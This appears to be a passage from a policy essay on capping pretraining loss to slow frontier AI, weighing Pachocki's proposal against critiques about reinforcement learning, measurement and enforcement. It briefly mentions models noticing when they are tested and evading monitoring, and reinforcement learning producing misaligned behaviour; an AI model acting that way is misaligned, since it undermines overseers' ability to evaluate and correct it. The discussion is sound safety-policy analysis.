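Both strategies need a rule for surprises. Under METR's template, a company has four weeks from the start of testing to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it can't, it halts development of its leading models until it can. The rule is strict because the company must stop whenever it can't rule out danger, even if it hasn't found any. Anthropic chose a milder measure in November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in release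 keeps a model from the public, but by itself it doesn't prevent theft of the model or limit how the company's own staff use it.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that leading developers agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go past it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim quotes his example of a milestone, a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Once developers reached the milestone, they would set the next limit.

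One advantage of using loss for this purpose is that a developer can predict it from small models, and so can usually tell before an expensive training run whether the result would cross the limit. The limit also doesn't depend on how fast research moves. If AI systems made research five times faster, forecasts by date would fail, but a model with a given loss would still be on the same side of the limit. Larsen and colleagues add that a number is harder to manipulate than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

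However, the proposal doesn't specify a capability. Since Pachocki doesn't know what will appear when loss reaches about 0.70, nobody can work out which safeguards to build or how long they would take. He predicts that at that level the main methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will be better at noticing when they are being tested. These predictions are a reason for caution, but they don't explain why the line should be at 0.70 rather than 0.74. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because they think companies should slow down now wherever the line is. Readers who disagree will want a better reason for choosing 0.70.

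The measurements need work. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code, which competitors can't use. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. He also suggests that comparisons between companies can wait, since the change in each company's loss from one model to the next matters more at first. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could fairly easily build a shared test set.

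Kaplan welcomed the proposal in December but saw three problems, described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. First, loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, a company could avoid the limit, giving up almost nothing, by changing its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in ways their developers don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

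The third problem is the most serious, because the limit itself would make it worse. Auditors can look for manipulation, and developers can add other measurements to cover what loss misses. But if companies agree to limit only pretraining, they will have a reason to push harder on the stage that is more likely to produce misaligned models.

Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Amodei's proposal that companies wait for a period after training a frontier-advancing model before using it to build stronger ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also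 plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. These measures reflect the dangers that planners worry about more directly than loss does, but without that access, outsiders would find them harder to check.

Larsen and colleagues think the limit is worthwhile even as proposed, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with later training, and such a researcher could then probably build something smarter despite the limit. They also want an independent referee, whom Pachocki doesn't name. The referee would have to rule on hard cases, such as a company that trains its models to predict several tokens at once, which makes their loss no longer comparable.

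Ivanov estimates that open-weight models improve 52% as fast when loss is held fixed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), which gives a rough idea of how long a limit might delay new capabilities. If the same held for the leading companies, a capability one year away would arrive in about 23 months. The planning figure should be 16 months, which comes from the fast end of the interval. In the worked example, the latest safe start would move from month 5 to month 10. The actual delay could be shorter, because companies under a limit would have more reason to concentrate on later training than the companies in Ivanov's data, which were not under one.

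Some of that time could also be lost later. Larsen and colleagues warn that while the limit held, researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods but not use them. Others could steal those methods, and a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once. If developers lifted the limit, capabilities could quickly return to near the old trend. A safeguard scheduled for the slower rate would then be late, so a planner who counts on the limit also has to forecast how long it will last.
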